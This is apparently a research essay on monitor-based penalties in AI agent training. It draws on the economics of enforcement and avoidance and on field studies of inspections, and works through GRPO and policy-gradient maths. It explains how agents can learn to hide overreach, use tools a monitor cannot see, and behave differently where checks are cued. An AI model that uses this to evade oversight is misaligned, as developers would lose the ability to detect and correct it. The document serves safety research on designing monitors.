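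The fine backfires because the driver pays for the detector once, and it then lowers the expected fine on every trip. Similarly, the policy in the worked example loses at most 5 points to concealment, no matter how much overreach it hides. If the points lost to concealment instead grow in proportion to the overreach, so that they equal $\frac{c}{2}(1-v)^2\,o$, visibility settles at $1 - F/c$ for any amount of overreach. Each unit of overreach then loses the policy $F - F^2/(2c)$ points in total, until concealment is complete. With $c = 10$, this loss exceeds the benefit of 2 for every penalty above about 2.25. Training then reaches restraint from any starting point as long as visibility adjusts quickly, so the narrowing range disappears.

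So the effect of a penalty depends largely on whether the agent loses points each time it hides something. An agent that needs a new, delicate workaround for each forbidden file is in the second situation. An agent that has found one tool the monitor can't see is closer to Jeff, because it can make the next forty deletions with the same tool without losing more points. If hiding takes away few enough points, the size of the penalty stops mattering in either case. With $c = 3$ in the proportional version, hiding a unit completely subtracts 1.5 points and the unit earns 2, so no penalty deters the agent.

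### What economists found about avoidance

Becker's case for rare checks and very large fines relied on fines using up no resources, since the money only changes hands. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, modeled offenders who can reduce their chance of being caught and fined. He concluded that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best, because larger fines lead offenders to put more resources into hiding.

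Friehe and Miceli (2016), in *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates*, write out a model of this kind. For a given level of policing, an offender chooses avoidance effort $x$ to minimize $p(x)\,s + x$, where $s$ is the sanction. The best choice satisfies

$$-p'(x)\,s = 1$$

which means that the offender keeps spending until the last dollar of hiding saves exactly one dollar of expected punishment. When the sanction rises, the same reduction in the detection chance saves more, so the offender hides more. The term $-p'(x)\,s$ is the counterpart of $F\,o\,\partial p/\partial v$, the push toward hiding in training.

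Malik's conclusion about waste requires avoidance to be costly and to respond to the fine, but it doesn't require crime to increase. Sanchirico gives examples of this waste. Some firms hire staff or outside auditors to make sure that employees destroy documents on schedule, and the chipmaker Rambus allegedly held an annual "shred day" with pizza, beer and champagne. Sanchirico concedes that systematic evidence on what avoidance costs is scarce.

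When an agent conceals its overreach, the developer loses the information needed to notice the problem. Subtracting points uses no resources, and the few steps an agent wastes may not matter much. The argument against the largest possible penalty still applies, but it now rests on the lost information instead of the waste.

The other half of Malik's paper applies less well to a developer who wants no overreach at all, because it involves letting some offenders go unpunished. Where deterring every offense isn't worthwhile, avoidance costs give the authorities a reason to screen people, that is, to treat them differently according to what they stand to gain. Sanchirico describes the extreme case, in which a court can see each offender's gain perfectly and punishes only those who gain less than they harm others. Those people are deterred and everyone else has nothing to fear, so nobody has a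 reason to hide.

The argument against maximal fines has exceptions. *Detection avoidance and deterrence* (Langlais, 2006) extends Malik's model to the case where offenders' avoidance and public spending on detection reinforce each other. If avoidance responds more to how often punishment happens than to how severe it is, the maximal fine is again always best. But in that model, tougher policy leads to fewer arrests and possibly more crimes.

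*Deterrence and avoidance* (Nussim and Tabbach, 2009) shows that heavier punishment or more enforcement may fail to deter crime, and may even increase it, because offenders can respond by putting more effort into avoiding punishment instead of switching to legal activity.

This effect requires more than the possibility of hiding. Stanley's proof rules it out for a person who decides only whether to commit a single offense under a fixed system of enforcement. Offenders must be able to vary how much crime they commit, and hiding must make additional crime more attractive. In an earlier paper, *Controlling Avoidance*, Tabbach and Nussim (2008) described avoidance and crime as "generally complements", so that more of one raises the return to the other, and warned that punishing avoidance may produce more of both. The worked example satisfies this condition, since lower visibility lowers the expected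 penalty for the next unit of overreach, and more overreach makes hiding more valuable. In the example, the effect also requires a policy that begins with enough overreach and visibility that adjusts quickly enough.

Friehe and Miceli found that a higher fine can also increase crime through the enforcer's response. People in their model face a single offense, so hiding alone can't make a higher fine backfire. Crime can rise only if the authority responds to the higher fine by putting less effort into enforcement, which might happen where hiding makes that effort less productive.

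In the worked example, doubling the penalty from 4 to 8 cuts the detection chance from 60% to 20% for a policy at one unit of overreach. Flags fall by two thirds just as overreach begins to grow, and a developer could easily mistake that drop for restraint. If the developer then checks fewer attempts, the deterrent weakens further.

The effect of a tougher penalty also depends on how the penalty rises with the size of the offense. Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues (2013), in *Crime and punishment: When tougher antitrust enforcement leads to higher overcharge*, modeled cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high, in which a firm can report the others in exchange for a smaller fine. If the authorities raise the fine by the same amount whatever the size of the overcharge, staying in the cartel becomes less attractive, so the members have to hide better to keep anyone from reporting.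 Because detection is then less likely, a larger overcharge becomes profitable. If the authorities instead make the fine rise more steeply with the overcharge, the overcharge falls.

The perverse effect in their model occurs only when firms can report one another, and it is weaker when firms keep their illegal profits after detection. But raising a penalty can backfire in training even without a cartel. Suppose a developer deducts 4 points per unit of detected overreach, and a policy overreaches by one unit. Visibility settles at 0.6, so an extra unit adds 2.4 points to the expected penalty, and overreach shrinks. The developer then adds a flat 2-point penalty for any detected overreach. The policy now loses 6 points if detected instead of 4, so visibility settles at 0.4. The flat penalty doesn't increase with the amount of overreach, so an extra unit now adds only $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$ points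 to the expected penalty, and overreach grows.

These results show only what can happen. Friehe and Miceli begin from "abundant empirical evidence" that heavier punishment deters crime, and Stanley expects a higher sanction to reduce crime in many, if not most, situations. The models give a developer reason to distrust a larger penalty when hiding takes little effort, can be reused and is quick to learn, and when the agent already overreaches a good deal. Outside those conditions, a larger penalty usually reduces overreach.

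Nussim and Tabbach also found that making the legal alternative more attractive, for instance through subsidies or job training, reduces both crime and avoidance. The equivalent for an agent is reducing $b$, the extra score that overreach earns over staying within the task. In the tidy-up task, the developer could fix the flaw that gives a point for removing the backup, or give credit for asking about it. When visibility adjusts quickly, a benefit of 2 and a penalty of 4 lead to restraint from any starting point below 1.25 units. Halving both doubles the range to 2.5 units, because the agent gains less from hiding when the penalty is smaller, and the smaller penalty is still enough to deter overreach when the benefit is also smaller.

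## What changes when the policy can tell which cases will be checked

An agent that cannot make its overreach harder to detect may still be able to tell which cases won't be checked. Suppose a developer compares folders before and after an attempt, but only for live projects, never for archives. The comparison reveals a lost backup whichever tool the agent used. The agent doesn't choose which kind of folder it works in, but it can see which kind it has and behave differently in each.

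Let $s$ be the context, $w(s)$ the share of attempts that take place in it, and $p(s)$ the chance of detection there. The policy can overreach by a different amount $o(s)$ in each context, so its average score, apart from the points for the task itself, is

$$J = \sum_s w(s)\,\bigl[\,b - p(s)F\,\bigr]\,o(s)$$

The slope of $J$ with respect to $o(s)$ is $w(s)\,[b - p(s)F]$, which doesn't depend on the detection chance in any other context. The break-even test therefore applies to each context separately. Training reduces overreach where $p(s)$ is above $b/F$ and increases it where $p(s)$ is below it.

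With $b = 2$ and $F = 8$, the break-even chance is 25%. Suppose project folders and archives are equally common, and the developer checks 60% of attempts in project folders and none in archives. That is 30% of all attempts, enough to select restraint everywhere if the developer spread the checks evenly. As it is, a unit of overreach averages −2.8 points in a project folder and +2 in an archive, so training removes overreach from the project folders and increases it in the archives. A larger penalty wouldn't help in the archives, because the developer never applies it there.

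Whether training selects restraint depends on the chance of detection given what the policy can observe. If the two kinds of folder look identical to the agent, it faces a 30% chance in both, and training selects restraint in both. Now suppose the file names suggest the right kind of folder with probability $\alpha$. When they suggest an archive, the chance of detection is $0.6(1-\alpha)$, which drops below 25% once $\alpha$ exceeds about 58%. A cue only a little better than a coin toss can therefore make overreach worthwhile in half of all attempts.

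### The case for checking in known places

Predictable checks waste effort in that example, but they can be the better choice when checks are scarce. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, made this argument about schools, where educators worry that students who know what an exam will cover will learn only that. He compared the problem to deterring speeding. If there are few police and drivers don't know where they are, the chance of a fine may be too small to slow drivers down anywhere. Telling drivers where the police are at least slows them down there.

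Suppose all contexts are equally common and the developer can check only 20% of attempts. If it spreads the checks evenly, they deter nothing, because 20% is below the break-even chance of 25%. If it instead checks just over 25% of attempts in just under 80% of contexts, and none in the rest, training selects restraint in every context that has checks. The table shows the share of contexts in which different ways of using the checks deter overreach.

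| Attempts the developer can check | Spread evenly | Just over 25% of attempts, in as many contexts as possible | Every attempt, in as many contexts as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | Just under 40% | 10% |
| 20% | None | Just under 80% | 20% |
| 24% | None | Just under 96% | 24% |
| 30% | All | All | 30% |

Concentrating checks in some contexts helps because checks deter overreach only above a threshold rate. A context where 20% of attempts are checked ends up with as much overreach as one with no checks, so the developer loses no deterrence by moving those checks elsewhere. Within each guarded context, the checks should still be random. The policy must be able to tell guarded contexts from unguarded ones, since otherwise it faces the 20% average everywhere, which is too low to deter it.

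Lazear concluded that incentives should be concentrated for people who find the desired action hard, so students who struggle to learn should be told exactly what the test requires. The equivalent for an agent is a task where overreach earns a lot. Suppose overreach earns 1 point per unit in half of contexts and 3 in the other half, and breaks even when the chance of a check is 12.5% and 37.5% respectively. Checking 20% of attempts in every context deters overreach only in the first half. A developer who checks slightly more than 12.5% of attempts there can use the remaining checks to deter overreach in nearly three quarters of the second half, which brings the total to almost 87% of contexts.

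Checks can also be concentrated in time. In *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) showed that occasional periods of unusually heavy surveillance can be part of the best police strategy for minimizing crime.

The case for concentrating checks is weaker for a developer than for the police, because a developer can raise the penalty more freely. At any penalty above 10 points, checking 20% of attempts in every context deters overreach in all of them. Concentration is useful when noise or false alarms rule out a larger penalty, but it requires a good estimate of $b$. If overreach actually earns 2.2 points, the break-even chance is 27.5%, and a developer who checks 26% of attempts in the guarded contexts fails to deter overreach in any of them.

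A more serious problem arises if the agent can move its overreach to places that aren't checked. Suppose it wants an access key that is stored in ten folders, and the developer checks eight of them. The agent can take the key from one of the other two, so the checks achieve nothing. Concentrating checks works only to the extent that the agent can't get the same thing elsewhere, as with a backup that exists in a single folder.

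### Inspections in Chilean fish markets

A field experiment in Chile compared predictable and unpredictable inspections. Each September, while the Pacific hake reproduces, Chile bans fishing and selling it. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries service to vary how inspectors enforced the ban at outdoor markets in 2015.

In their model, a vendor can sell hake openly, sell it defensively (for example, by hiding it) or not sell it. Let $b$ be the gain from selling, $F$ the fine and $q$ the chance of an inspection as the vendor sees it. An inspector always fines a vendor who sells openly. Defensive selling costs $h$ and avoids the fine with probability $g$. The expected gains are

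$$\text{openly: } b - qF \qquad \text{defensively: } b - q(1-g)F - h \qquad \text{not at all: } 0$$

If $g$ is no larger than $h/b$, hiding is never worthwhile and the usual break-even rule applies. Otherwise the vendor sells openly when $q$ is at most $h/(gF)$, defensively when $q$ is between $h/(gF)$ and $(b-h)/\bigl((1-g)F\bigr)$, and not at all when $q$ is higher. With $b = 2$, $F = 8$, $h = 0.5$ and $g = 0.6$, the vendor starts hiding when the chance of an inspection passes about 10% and stops selling only at about 47%. Without the option to hide, it would stop selling at 25%.

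Vendors in the model estimate the chance of an inspection from past inspections, so an extra visit deters them by raising that estimate. But they also learn more from each visit about what inspectors miss, which raises $g$. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's simulations, frequent visits reduced sales faster at first, did worse than infrequent visits between about the 12th and 24th periods, and then did better again.

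The argument for concentration also holds in the model. If vendors alternate between two markets and inspectors have too few visits to deter sales in both, the best long-run policy is to target one. With the numbers above, a 35% chance of inspection in each market does not stop sales in either, but raising the chance to 70% in one market stops sales there. If inspectors have enough visits to raise the chance above 47% in both markets, an even split is better. In the simulations, unpredictable visits worked better in the short run, which is what the experiment measured.

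The experiment covered 106 circuits, groups of vendors who move together between markets on set days of the week. The researchers randomly assigned 83 circuits to inspections. In 39 of these, inspectors were to follow a consistent weekly schedule, and in the other 44 the researchers varied the day. They separately assigned 49 of the 83 to one visit a week and the other 34 to more frequent visits. A vendor caught with illegal hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. The inspectors didn't know about the study.

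To measure sales independently of the inspections, the researchers sent 29 mystery shoppers who looked like typical customers on about 900 visits to stalls. The shoppers asked for hake even when none was on display. Some vendors kept it in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and said they had frozen it in August, before the ban, though many admitted to the shoppers that it was fresh. Inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors for "frozen" hake. They reported illegal hake at 11% of the stalls they checked, about a third of the rate the shoppers found.

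The share of stalls displaying fresh hake fell 17.8 percentage points more in markets with inspections but no information campaign than in control markets, where sales also fell that month. When the researchers also counted hidden and frozen hake, the difference was 13.0 points and not statistically significant. The inspections clearly reduced the hake an inspector could see, but the evidence that they reduced total sales is weaker.

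Unpredictable inspections reduced the availability of hake, counting all forms, by 19.2 points, compared with 6.0 for predictable ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.036). Unpredictable inspections cost 10% more to run because inspectors had to be on call for longer, but Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak estimate that they cost $4.51 per fish saved, compared with $13.11 for predictable ones.

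Vendors seem to have moved their sales to the days and places without inspections. In the second half of September, the same vendor tended to sell more hake on weekdays without inspections than on weekdays with them. This evidence is only suggestive because the fisheries service chose which market in a circuit to inspect, partly for logistical reasons, and the researchers had not specified their tests of learning in advance.

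Unpredictable circuits also received slightly more visits on average (about 2.7 against 2.4), which could explain a little of the gap. Roughly three in ten circuits assigned to inspections had no recorded visit, so the estimates describe the effect of a planned schedule that inspectors only partly carried out.

The paper also argues that frequent inspections backfired because they taught vendors to hide their hake sooner. Frequent visits reduced sales by 7.0 points and less frequent visits by 16.2, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.28). The evidence that vendors learned to hide the fish is stronger. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected areas either hid it or passed it off as frozen, while these practices did not spread in areas without inspections.

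In some areas the government instead sent letters, flyers and posters asking consumers not to buy hake, which lowers the vendor's gain $b$ without changing the fine. The campaign reduced total sales by 13.1 points, about as much as inspections did, though the estimate was just short of statistical significance. The shoppers found no hidden or frozen hake in areas that had only the campaign. That fits the earlier argument that lowering the benefit of a violation, unlike raising the penalty, gives nobody a reason to hide it.

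### Appointments, checkpoints and calendars

Fish vendors had to work out the inspectors' schedule for themselves, but some kitchens in Maricopa County, Arizona, knew when they would be inspected. From May 2020, because of the pandemic, health inspectors there used prearranged video calls to check food establishments that served vulnerable people, such as hospitals and nursing homes. Most other establishments still had unannounced inspections in person.

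Video inspections might report fewer violations only because a camera misses things that an inspector in the room would notice. To separate this from the effect of advance notice, Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, tracked five violations that inspectors detect by testing, whether by video or in person. Compared with in-person inspections over the same period, video inspections found 53% fewer of these violations relative to earlier levels. The decrease disappeared entirely at the next in-person visit, which suggests that the kitchens corrected problems for the appointment and then let them return.

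The total number of violations recorded fell by 41% in the video inspections. At the first in-person inspection afterwards, it was 28% above the average from before the change. If the kitchens had only tidied up for their appointments, violations should have returned to the old level. The excess suggests that compliance between inspections got worse, as expected when the chance of detection falls. The county did not assign the formats at random, and the pandemic changed many other things in hospitals and nursing homes, so the size of this effect is less certain than its direction.

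In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned police stations in the Indian state of Rajasthan to set up drunk-driving checkpoints either at the best location every time or at three locations in random rotation. Other stations had no crackdown. Rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect on either. The researchers counted accidents across each station's whole area, so if drivers had only switched to other roads there, their accidents would still have been counted.

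Police caught a steady number of drunk drivers each night at rotating checkpoints, but fewer over time at fixed ones. A police chief who looked only at arrests might have concluded that the fixed checkpoints were working better. A developer who checks only project folders could make the same mistake, since flags there fall to zero while overreach grows in the archives.

The study also gives some support to concentrating checks on one road. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model of how drivers learn about checkpoints and used it to simulate other strategies. Given what drivers believed at the start, the best campaign lasted 100 days, long enough to convince them that police were checking every road. If drivers had held correct beliefs about the police strategy, the best campaign would have lasted 20 days, with 90% of checkpoints on the preferred road. So the best way to deploy checks depends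 on what drivers already expect as well as on how many checks the police can carry out.

Many air pollution monitoring sites in the United States measure particulates only one day in six, partly because daily measurement costs about twice as much, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air near these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. There was no such gap around sites that measured every day, whose schedule was just as public.

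The average gap is small, but it rose above 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit and was almost zero when its air had been clean. The penalties apply to counties that exceed the limit, so a county well below it has little to lose from an extra day of pollution. Local governments may have contributed to the gap, since they were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue public air-quality warnings, which ask residents to pollute less. When a site stopped monitoring, the gap closed because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored. Polluters had apparently been cutting back on those days, not moving their emissions to other days. The monitoring schedule thus led to some restraint on one day in six, but it also made the official measurements too low.

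In these cases the checks followed a schedule that the polluters and drivers didn't set. Anyone who can switch off a monitor controls detection directly and doesn't need to predict it. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) studied the strategic shutdown of pollution monitors in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*. They tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with suspicious patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

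A cue can also appear once a check is under way. *Visible or Covert?* (Wallimann, Brütsch and Huber, 2026) analyzed 178,686 inspection records from Switzerland's largest regional bus operator and estimated that uniformed inspectors caught about 26% fewer fare evaders per hour than plainclothes ones. Some passengers may have paid when they saw the uniform, and others may have avoided the inspection. The catch rate alone can't separate the two. An agent would have a similar cue if a monitoring program appeared in its list of running processes only during audits.

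An authority has to check some of the cases it rarely checks to learn what happens in them. The US Internal Revenue Service audits suspicious tax returns to recover money, but it also examines about 15,000 returns a year from a random sample to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) used past audit data to test ways of combining these two aims. Auditing only the returns with the highest predicted yield produced substantially biased estimates of total unpaid tax, and even a small amount of random selection greatly reduced the bias.

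A developer who concentrates checks in some contexts can keep a few back to measure overreach in the rest. If the developer can check 20% of all attempts and checks 25.5% of attempts in 76% of contexts, enough capacity remains to check about 2.6% of attempts in the other contexts. That is far too few to deter overreach there, but over thousands of attempts it would show how much there is.

### From people to trained policies

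Vendors and drivers know what an inspector is, but a policy can learn to respond to checks without that knowledge, because training changes the probability of an attempt *given the task*, and the task includes everything the agent can see. If overreach loses points only when certain file names are present, training makes overreach less likely when those names are present. So the central result of the field studies, that people hold back where checks are likely and carry on elsewhere, should also apply to trained policies. The sizes of the effects don't transfer, because they depend on what hake was worth to a Chilean vendor or how many other roads a driver in Rajasthan could take.

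The closest match among these models is Banerjee and colleagues' model of drivers. It treats each driver as facing a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results. The driver sometimes picks a road partly to find out whether police are there. The basic policy-gradient update includes no reward for gathering information and relies on random variation between attempts, so a policy may take longer than such a driver to discover an unguarded context.

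Trained policies also differ from people in how lessons spread between contexts. A language model uses the same parameters in every folder, so a penalty in one kind of folder can change its behavior in the other. To see how much, return to the developer who checks 60% of attempts in project folders and none in archives. Write overreach as $m + d$ in project folders and $m - d$ in archives, so that $m$ is the shared tendency to overreach and $d$ is the difference between the two. The slopes are

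$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial m} = \tfrac{1}{2}(-2.8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2) = -0.4, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial d} = \tfrac{1}{2}(-2.8) - \tfrac{1}{2}(2) = -2.4$$

The pressure to treat the folders differently is six times as strong as the pressure to overreach less overall. If the developer spread the same number of checks evenly, the slope for overall overreach would still be −0.4, but the slope for treating the folders differently would be zero.

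Overreach in the archives, $m - d$, falls at first only if $m$ falls faster than $d$. Since the slope for $d$ is six times as steep, $m$ would have to respond more than six times as strongly to each unit of slope. This could happen if the cue is hard to pick up, for instance if it depends on a date buried in a long log. Restraint would then spread to the archives for a while, and a developer who stopped training then would have a better-behaved agent than the break-even test predicts. The effect is temporary because once the agent stops overreaching in project folders, it no longer gets penalties there, and the points it earns in the archives push overreach back up.

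Announcing checks also affects a policy differently from a person. A driver who hears about a speed trap can slow down before getting a fine. A policy learns from scores, so an announcement changes its behavior only if the announcement appears in its instructions and the policy already tends to act on such text. Lazear's argument still applies to a policy that was never told about the checks, as long as it can observe some feature that separates the checked contexts from the others and trains long enough to use it.

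In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, vendors learn about loopholes from every inspection, whether or not they were selling illegal fish at the time, but a policy learns about a loophole only from attempts that use it. If it never overreaches in archives during training, it never gets the extra points, so training doesn't reinforce overreach there. Restraint can also outlast the checks that produced it, because when nearly every attempt in a context is careful, there are almost no unpunished violations to reinforce.

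A developer with few checks might exploit this by checking one group of contexts until overreach there has almost vanished, then moving on to the next. But the restraint left behind would be fragile, because the agent would still occasionally overreach by chance and score well, and what it learned in contexts not yet checked could spread back through the shared parameters.

People also remain subject to inspection, whereas an agent may be deployed with its parameters fixed and receive no further penalties. The break-even test can't be used to predict behavior in situations that never occur in training, because they don't affect the average score. The agent's behavior in those situations depends on which training contexts they resemble. If a customer's files look more like the archives than the project folders, the agent may overreach with them as it learned to in the archives, even if archives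 were only a small part of its training.

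## How sampling and the training algorithm alter the argument

The break-even test compares the benefit of overreach with the average penalty, $pF$, but training never applies that average. Each attempt incurs either the full penalty, $F$, if a check catches it, or no penalty, and the update uses the resulting score. Policy-gradient methods estimate the slope of the average score from a sample of attempts, and two penalty schemes with the same average can give estimates of very different quality.

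### Rare penalties need more attempts

Suppose overreach earns 2 points per unit. One developer catches 30% of it and subtracts 10 points per unit caught, while another catches 1.5% and subtracts 200. The expected penalty is 3 points per unit in both cases, so overreach loses 1 point per unit on average, and by the break-even test both schemes should teach restraint.

The penalty on a single overreaching attempt has variance $F^2p(1-p)$. Over $n$ attempts, the standard error, which is the typical gap between the sample average and the true one, is $F\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. It shrinks to the margin of 1 point when

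$$n = F^2\,p(1-p) = (pF)^2\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

That is 21 attempts for the first scheme and about 590 for the second. Even then, the sample average is negative, as it should be, only about 80% of the time under the first scheme and 88% under the second. Halving the standard error takes four times as many attempts.

For a risk-neutral offender in Becker's model, halving the chance of punishment and doubling its size leaves deterrence unchanged. In training, the same swap at least doubles the number of attempts needed to produce the same learning. Rarer checks also require a similar amount of checking overall, spread over a much longer period of training. The first developer catches about 6 of the 21 attempts, and the second about 9 of the 590. If checks always detect overreach, these are also the numbers of overreaching attempts that each developer has to check.

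Wong, Engels and Nanda sampled 16 answers to each of 16 prompts at every training step in the coding experiments of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, for a total of 256 attempts per step. If all 256 overreached by one unit, the standard error would be about 0.3 points under the first scheme and 1.5 under the second. If only one attempt in ten overreached, the second scheme would produce no penalty in about two thirds of steps, and the updates in those steps would be computed as if overreach were worth 2 points. These errors cancel over many steps as long as each step is small, so rare checks require a smaller step size or a longer run.

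They cancel only if the rare large penalties keep their full weight. Wong and colleagues used gradient clipping, a common safeguard that shrinks any update above a fixed size. If clipping shrinks the few updates that contain a 200-point penalty but not the others, overreach no longer averages −1 in its effect on training.

### How GRPO limits the effect of a large penalty

GRPO rescales scores in a way that has a similar effect. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, give its formula for the normalized score of answer $i$ in a group:

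$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

Here $r$ stands for the scores of the group, std is their standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose $G$ answers score the same except that one loses $F$ points to a penalty. That answer lies $F(G-1)/G$ below the mean, and the standard deviation is $F\sqrt{G-1}/G$. Dividing one by the other gives

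$$A = -\sqrt{G-1}$$

The size of the penalty doesn't affect the normalized scores. In a group of 16, the penalized answer gets −√15, or about −3.9, and each of the others gets about +0.26, whether the penalty was 10 points or 200. No answer in a group of that size can get a score further from zero than the penalized answer's. Some versions of the formula, including the one in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), use a slightly different standard deviation, which gives −3.75 instead.

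A single penalty therefore has a limited effect, and this can reverse the result of training. In the example groups, eight answers are careful and score 0, while the other eight overreach by one unit. The table shows how far the overreaching answers lie from the group's mean, averaged over many groups.

| Scheme | Expected penalty | Attempts for a standard error of 1 | Without dividing by the standard deviation | With the division |
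|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% caught, 10 points | 3 | 21 | −0.5 | −0.08 |
| 1.5% caught, 200 points | 3 | about 590 | −0.5 | +0.86 |

Under the second scheme, 89% of these groups contain no penalty. In those groups, the overreaching answers get +1 and the careful ones get −1. When a check catches one answer, the 200-point penalty makes the standard deviation so large that the eight overreaching answers still average only −0.24. Training therefore reinforces overreach, even though overreach loses a point on average.

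A bigger penalty can't correct this, because the average in a group with one caught answer approaches −0.26 as $F$ grows without limit. In these evenly split groups, if the detection chance is below about 16%, training favors overreach at any penalty. The 16% threshold applies when scores differ only because of overreach and penalties. If some attempts also fail at the task itself, groups without a penalty have a larger standard deviation too, and the distortion is smaller.

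Bereket and Leskovec found the same kind of distortion in a different task. They trained models to predict the probability of a random yes-or-no outcome, and scored all the predictions in a group against the same observed outcome. In a simulation with 10,000 questions, GRPO drove predictions to the lowest available probability for outcomes less likely than not and to the highest for the rest. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.239. When they removed the division by the standard deviation, the gap fell to 0.002. The same change reduced the gap from 0.292 to 0.036 for a language model, Qwen3-4B, predicting the results of gene experiments. An overconfident prediction usually scores well but occasionally scores very badly, and the division reduces the influence of the groups in which it scores badly.

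Their setup corresponds to a developer who audits whole groups of answers. In an evenly split group, overreach gets −1 if the developer audits the group and +1 otherwise. Auditing 30% of groups gives overreach an average of +0.4, and no penalty deters it unless the developer audits more than half of the groups.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the division by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) attributes the difference in what such methods optimize to how they treat the standard deviation, rather than to their choice of baseline. Larger groups also help. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that GRPO's direction approaches the true policy gradient as the group size $G$ grows, with an error proportional to $1/G$. Without the division, however, a 200-point penalty and its noise both count in full again, so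 a developer who relies on rare, severe penalties has to accept either the noise or the bias.

### Training can reinforce only what varies

In the evenly split groups, each update could compare careful answers with overreaching ones, but an agent that nearly always overreaches produces few or no careful answers to compare. If each answer has a 1% chance of detection and all 16 answers in a group overreach equally, the chance that no check catches any of them is $0.99^{16}$, or about 85%. In that case all the scores are identical, so the agent learns nothing from the group.

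In the other 15% of groups, the scores differ only because of who was caught. Let every answer overreach by $o$, and let $X_i$ be 1 if a check catches answer $i$ and 0 otherwise. Before any division, the answer's score relative to the group's mean is

$$r_i - \bar r = -F\,o\,(X_i - \bar X)$$

The benefit $b$ cancels because every answer received it. On average, $X_i$ equals $p_i$, the answer's chance of detection. If detection is random, all the $p_i$ are equal and the expected difference is zero. Each update still pushes the policy away from whatever the caught answer contained, such as an unusual file name or a longer closing message, but these pushes cancel over many groups. If detection is controllable, answers with a lower $p_i$ score above the mean on average, so the update reinforces whatever made them harder to catch. The group provides no pressure to overreach less in either case.

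The imitation model of Kolokoltsov and colleagues has the same property. Their equation for the share of violators, $x$, contains the factor $x(1-x)$, the variance of a yes-or-no choice. When nearly everyone violates, this factor is close to zero, so violation declines very slowly however large the fine. Similarly, training can't make a policy less visible if all its attempts are equally visible.

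In the tidy-up task, what the agent learns depends heavily on which alternatives it happens to try. Suppose deleting the backup earns 2 points, the penalty is 8, and the monitor reads every shell log but only shell logs. A shell deletion then scores −6, a careful attempt 0, and a deletion with the editing tool +2. The table gives GRPO's normalized scores for three groups of 16 attempts.

| Group | Shell deletion | Careful attempt | Edit-tool deletion |
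|---|---|---|---|
| 12 shell, 4 careful | −0.58 | +1.73 | none sampled |
| 12 shell, 4 edit-tool | −0.58 | none sampled | +1.73 |
| 8 shell, 4 careful, 4 edit-tool | −0.98 | +0.70 | +1.26 |

Training can reinforce only restraint in the first group, where no answer hides anything, but it reinforces concealment just as strongly in the second, where no answer is careful. A smaller penalty wouldn't weaken this effect, because the penalty is the only source of variation in the second group. The edit-tool deletions get +1.73 whether the monitor subtracts 8 points or half a point.

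In the third group, both alternatives gain at the expense of the shell deletion, so a developer would see careful attempts become more common until the shell deletions are gone. After that, careful attempts at 0 compete only with edit-tool deletions at +2, and training makes careful attempts less common. An early rise in restraint is therefore weak evidence about where the run will end, unless the developer also knows that no hidden alternative is becoming more common.

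### Exploration, starting behavior and KL regularization

Exploration, the variation in what a policy tries during training, determines whether a way of hiding ever appears in a group. A run of 400 steps with 256 attempts each, as in Wong and colleagues' coding experiments, contains 102,400 attempts. If the agent hides its overreach by chance once in a million attempts, a run has about a 10% chance of containing at least one example. If the rate is one in 100,000, the chance is 64%, and at one in 10,000 an example is almost certain. These figures assume a fixed rate, but in practice the rate shifts as training changes the policy, and it falls if the agent stops overreaching early.

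The first example of concealment can have a large effect. If checks catch the other 15 answers in its group, the hidden one gets an advantage of +√15, the largest that GRPO can give in a group of 16. A single example may not establish the behavior, but it makes the next one more likely.

Developers control exploration partly through how they sample. Wong and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which favors likely words, and excluded the least likely words, which make up the last 5% of probability at each point. A way of hiding that requires an excluded word can't appear until training has made that word more likely. But the same settings also suppress rare careful attempts, so narrow sampling protects against concealment only if the agent is already careful fairly often.

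The training algorithm also affects whether a model learns honesty or evasion. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) compared GRPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers without generating its own. In their setting, a lie detector influenced which answers the training data rewarded. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares their scores, which isolates the features that get a lie past the detector. DPO trains on one truthful and one deceptive answer to each question, and such pairs make it much harder to learn what the detector misses. GRPO ended in evasion far more often when the detector missed many lies. But DPO's protection comes from its data, and a fixed set full of successful evasions would teach evasion directly.

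An agent's behavior at the start of training determines how many of the first groups include a careful attempt. If 1% of its attempts are careful, only 15% of groups of 16 include one. If 10% are careful, 81% do. A developer can raise the share of careful attempts before penalties begin, for instance by training the model to imitate examples of careful work. Easier tasks may also help, since Wong and colleagues found less reward hacking when the model could solve more of the problems honestly. As in the earlier model of visibility, a policy that starts with less overreach also gains less from hiding it.

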